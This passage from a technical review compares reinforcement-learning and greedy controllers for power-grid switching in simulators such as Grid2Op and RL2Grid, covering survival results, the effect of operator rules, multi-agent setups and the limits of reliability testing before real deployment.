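Their greedy agent simulates every available action one step ahead and chooses the one that gives the lowest maximum line loading. The learned agent is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy through small changes, and chooses switching actions without simulating them. Both agents act only when a line exceeds 95 per cent of its limit, and both reconnect lines by rule. The last row of the table shows PPO agents that combined the settings that worked best in separate experiments, one for the tests without an opponent and another for the tests with one.

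| Controller | Scenarios completed, no opponent | Steps survived, no opponent | Steps survived, with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy lookahead | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |
| PPO | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO trained with opponent | 35.4% | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| PPO with combined settings | 94.0% | 96.9% | 8.6% |

The learned agents did clearly better than doing nothing, but none of those in the table beat the greedy agent. With an opponent, no controller completed any scenario, and even the greedy agent lasted only about two and a half days. The opponent may have been too strong. Van der Sar and colleagues cite earlier work in which losing certain lines made this grid almost impossible to operate.

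The learned agent's main advantage was speed. It needed about 2 milliseconds for a decision, while the greedy agent needed 370 milliseconds to test 133 actions. At that rate, testing 70,000 actions would take more than three minutes, and each simulation takes longer on a larger grid. A learned policy can narrow the choice to a few actions worth simulating, an approach the 2020 teams used.

The comparison also includes the same type of agent trained with and without an opponent, a test missing from the 2020 results. Training with the opponent raised survival under attack from 4.7 to 5.7 per cent but lowered survival without attacks from 87.3 to 57.9 per cent. Some other training settings also differed, so the opponent may not explain the whole change. Still, these results support opponent training less than the competition scores did.

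### How much the rules matter

The line loading at which the PPO agent begins to act is set by hand, and it had a larger effect than most changes to the learning method. When Van der Sar and colleagues set this threshold to 80 per cent in both training and testing, the agent completed 13 per cent of the scenarios without an opponent. It completed 47 per cent with a threshold of 90 per cent, and 93 per cent with a threshold of 99 per cent.

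An agent that acts too early may disturb a grid that would have been fine without it. But the threshold for acting can't rise much further, because once a line is overloaded, the agent has only a few steps before the protection disconnects the line.

The rule for reconnecting lines made little difference without an opponent, because few lines disconnected. Against an opponent, it raised survival from about 2.4 to 4.8 per cent for agents trained without the rule. These agents had learned nothing about reconnecting lines, so the gain came entirely from the rule.

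The choice of reward mattered much less. With a constant reward for each step and zero at game over, the agent completed 78.4 per cent of the scenarios. With a reward for spare line capacity, a bonus of 500 for finishing and a penalty of 300 for a game over, it completed 81 per cent. Four other rewards gave results between 71.6 and 78.6 per cent. On this small grid, the agents learned similar behaviour under very different game-over penalties, although in theory the penalty can change which policy is best. These results don't show whether the same would hold where staying safe means giving up more reward.

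### Results on larger grids

Marchesini and colleagues tested common algorithms on month-long scenarios in RL2Grid, their 2025 benchmark. Besides PPO, they used the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied.

Each algorithm ran first without operator rules, then with either of two rules. Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while all lines are below 95 per cent of their limits. Under the recovery rule, it uses these periods to restore the original arrangement, one substation at a time. Each cell of the table gives the average survival for DQN, PPO and SAC, in that order. In every test, the agent could choose from 50 switching actions that had worked well in earlier simulations.

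| Test grid | No rules | Idle rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.07 / 0.74 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.99 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.97 / 0.16 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.29 / 0.13 |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 0.06 / 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.07 / 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.28 / 0.19 |

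On the smallest grid, PPO with the idle rule survived almost the whole month. On the larger grids, the best result was 0.29 of the month, or about eight days. Without rules, DQN lasted only two days on the smallest grid. In other studies, a controller that never acts usually lasted longer than that on the same grid, so the DQN agent probably did harm by acting when nothing was wrong.

The rules helped in nearly every case, even though the agents that used them trained for fewer steps within the same 48-hour limit. It is harder to say how much learning added on the larger grids, because the table has no result for a controller that only follows the rules. Training beyond 48 hours might improve the results.

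PPO agents that changed generators' output instead of switching connections still kept the smallest grid running for only 17% of the month, and the 118-substation grid with an opponent and batteries for only 25%.

Marchesini and colleagues also tried a version of PPO with explicit safety constraints, either on lost demand and grid splits or on overloaded lines. The constrained agents had trouble keeping even the 14-substation grid running and often exceeded their limits. They also overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents, probably because they never learned to run the grid well.

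### Dividing the grid among several agents

A large grid has too many possible actions for one agent to explore, so some researchers divide control among several agents. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent its own group of substations. On the 14-substation grid, three agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO kept the grid running for 79% of the scenario on two years of test data. A single PPO agent that could see and control the whole grid kept it running for 38%, and a controller that never acted did so for 18%.

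The single agent scored well below the 0.74 that PPO reached without rules in RL2Grid. It chose from roughly 200 actions rather than 50 preselected ones, which may explain part of the difference.

The idle rule, which had helped single agents in RL2Grid, reduced survival to about 0.2 here. According to the researchers, multiple agents need to practice coordinating a series of changes, and the rule gives them fewer chances to do so. An operator's rule that improves a finished controller can therefore still prevent agents from learning to cooperate.

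On the 118-substation grid, the same multi-agent method failed at switching connections, with survival close to zero. The researchers give several reasons. Good sequences of actions are extremely rare among so many possibilities, and an action that relieves one area can overload a distant line. Each agent sees only its own area and may receive the penalty later, so it has difficulty telling which action caused it. An early random action can also leave the grid in a state it can't recover from, so the agent gets little practice before the game over.

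Agents that changed generators' output did better on this grid. Over week-long scenarios, the multi-agent version of PPO survived 0.58 and a single PPO agent survived 0.67, though the single agent needed about ten million training steps. A program that only reconnected lines survived 0.34, and one that never acted survived 0.29. Because the learned agents also used the reconnection rule, the difference between 0.34 and 0.67 is a reasonable estimate of what learning added. A third learned controller, based on SAC, survived 0.25, which is less than the program that never acted.

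Fabrizio et al. divided the 14-substation grid by power line instead. Twenty agents each controlled the switching around one line, and a manager decided which of them should act. A graph neural network gave each agent information about its surroundings by passing information between connected parts of the grid. The agents first learned from the decisions of a simulation-based expert program.

The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and averaged how long each version lasted over only ten validation scenarios. The version without an extra reward signal lasted 5,667 steps, the version without the expert's demonstrations lasted 1,985, and the version without the graph network lasted 1,206. Much of the agent's skill therefore depended on copying the expert, a program that used lookahead, although the finished agent ran much faster.

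### What the results imply for real outages

In van der Sar and colleagues' experiments, the best version of PPO completed 97.8 per cent of the month-long scenarios with no opponent. If every month carried the same risk, it would reach game over, the equivalent of a regional blackout, about every three and a half years, which is more often than any transmission operator would accept.

This figure doesn't predict a real blackout rate, because many game overs would be much smaller outages in reality and scenarios can be harder than an ordinary week. The competition organisers chose scenarios to include a range of difficult conditions, such as high demand and high renewable output.

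The tests are also too short to demonstrate the reliability of a real grid. An agent that completed all 24 weeks of the 2020 test could still fail in up to 12 per cent of weeks, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The greedy agent completed all of its roughly 100 months, but it could still have a game over as often as once every two and a half years.

To show with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in 20 years, a researcher would need about 60 simulated years without a failure. Recent Grid2Op versions could simulate those years on the 118-substation grid in about an hour and a half, plus the agent's computing time. Longer tests are therefore feasible, but they would measure reliability only under the simulator's assumptions.

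Some of those assumptions make the task easier than real operation. In RL2Grid, the demand and generation data are synthetic, and the simulator lets agents connect equipment in ways that many real substations don't allow. Experts also disagree about how often operators can switch equipment without wearing it out. Marchesini and colleagues point out that operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, whereas the simulator allows an overload for a few steps before disconnecting the line. An agent can learn to take advantage of those steps by leaving the line overloaded.

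The multi-agent benchmark also leaves out very fast electrical changes and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment and of the inverters that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid.

Grid size is another obstacle, because real operators manage hundreds or thousands of nodes and current agents already struggle with 118 substations. Random line attacks also don't replace the n-1 rule, since an agent may survive only because the opponent never chose the most dangerous line. Marchesini and colleagues recommend systematically checking the loss of each element, or using opponents designed to find a particular agent's weaknesses.

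All the survival results described here come from simulators. Marchesini and colleagues say that agents trained on their multi-agent benchmark are not directly deployable on real grids. Marot and colleagues recommend using a trained agent as an assistant that suggests actions to an operator.

Before agents are used more widely, the multi-agent benchmark's developers suggest offline simulation, safety filters that block dangerous actions, and shadow mode, in which an agent runs alongside the operators without controlling anything. A shadow trial could use real data and compare the agent's proposals with what the operators did. It would need measures other than how long the grid keeps running, because the grid would follow the operators' decisions and might not black out during the trial. Researchers could instead simulate each proposal, check whether the grid would still meet the n-1 rule,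 and compare the proposal's cost with the cost of the operators' action.
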